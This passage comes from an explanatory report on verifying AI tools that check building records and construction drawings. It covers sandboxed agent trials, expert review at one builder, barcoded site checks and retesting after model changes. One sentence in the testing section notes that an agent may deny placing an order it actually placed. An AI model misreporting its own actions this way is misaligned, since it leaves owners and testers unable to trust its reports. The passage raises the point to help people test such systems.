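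*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that, across 12 models and 144 high-stakes scenarios, telling agents explicitly when to quit made them substantially safer with little loss of usefulness. For expensive or dangerous actions, though, an owner shouldn't rely on the model's judgement alone. Software rules can block these actions even if the agent misses the conflict. For example, the ordering software can reject any request for a non-returnable part unless a person has attached a recent photograph of the nameplate, and the permit software can require a locator's report.

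Testers should try the agent on a copy of the ordering system that doesn't send anything to suppliers. They can give it matched pairs of tasks, one with consistent records and one with conflicting records, and count the orders in the system's log. They shouldn't rely on the agent's report, because the agent may say it didn't place an order when it did.

### How one builder uses people to check

Novo Construction, a California builder, uses an AI tool called BuildCheck to compare packages of drawings, which is tedious to do by hand. Thibault (2026) discusses the time this saves in *Trust but verify*, an interview for the trade publication Construction Dive. According to Novo's *AI & Technology* page, the company uses the tool before construction starts to find problems early and reduce later queries and changes. BuildCheck's maker says in Construction Executive's *A New Vision for AI* that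 construction experts verify every result before a customer receives it.

An expert who checks the results against the drawings can catch a misread dimension or a false conflict. But this doesn't test whether the finished building matches the drawings, since it hasn't been built yet. Novo also takes 360-degree photographs of its sites and maps them to the project model. Photographs like these could help an owner check a pipe's route later, if somebody took them before the wall covered the pipe.

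### Putting the results back into the records

Each site check should correct the record as well as test the system. The National Academies' *Asset Information Handover Guidelines from Planning and Construction to Operations and Maintenance* (2024), written for airports, sets out a procedure that other owners could adapt. Somebody goes to each item and checks that it exists, is in the right place and matches its nameplate data. They attach a barcode to it and enter the code in its record, then update the digital model to match what they found. A plant room can have four identical pumps, and without barcodes a result for one could easily end up in the record of another. The guidelines recommend doing this work during installation, before walls and ceilings hide the equipment.

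A check that finds a record correct is worth entering too. In the worked example, staff who visit all 380 flagged items correct 240 records and confirm 140. If they enter only the corrections, the system gets no new information about the other 140 and will wrongly flag them again next time. The 60 wrong records it missed will also remain, so staff need to keep checking a random sample of unflagged records.

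Each check also provides a labelled example for training. Staff should save the question, the system's reply, the files as they were before any correction, and what the inspector found and how. They should also note whether they picked the item at random or because of a flag, so that they can correct for verification bias. They should keep some of the random results out of training and use them to test the next version.

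The owner has to repeat the trial because the buildings, the records and the model all change. Checking 25 random unflagged records a month adds up to 300 a year, enough to reach the 1% limit if none is wrong. But if the supplier replaces the model in June, the year's results cover two systems. Staff can first run the new model on the saved files and questions, which needs no site visits because they already know what the inspector found. They then need new site checks for records that have arrived since, and a separate sample from any recently refurbished building.
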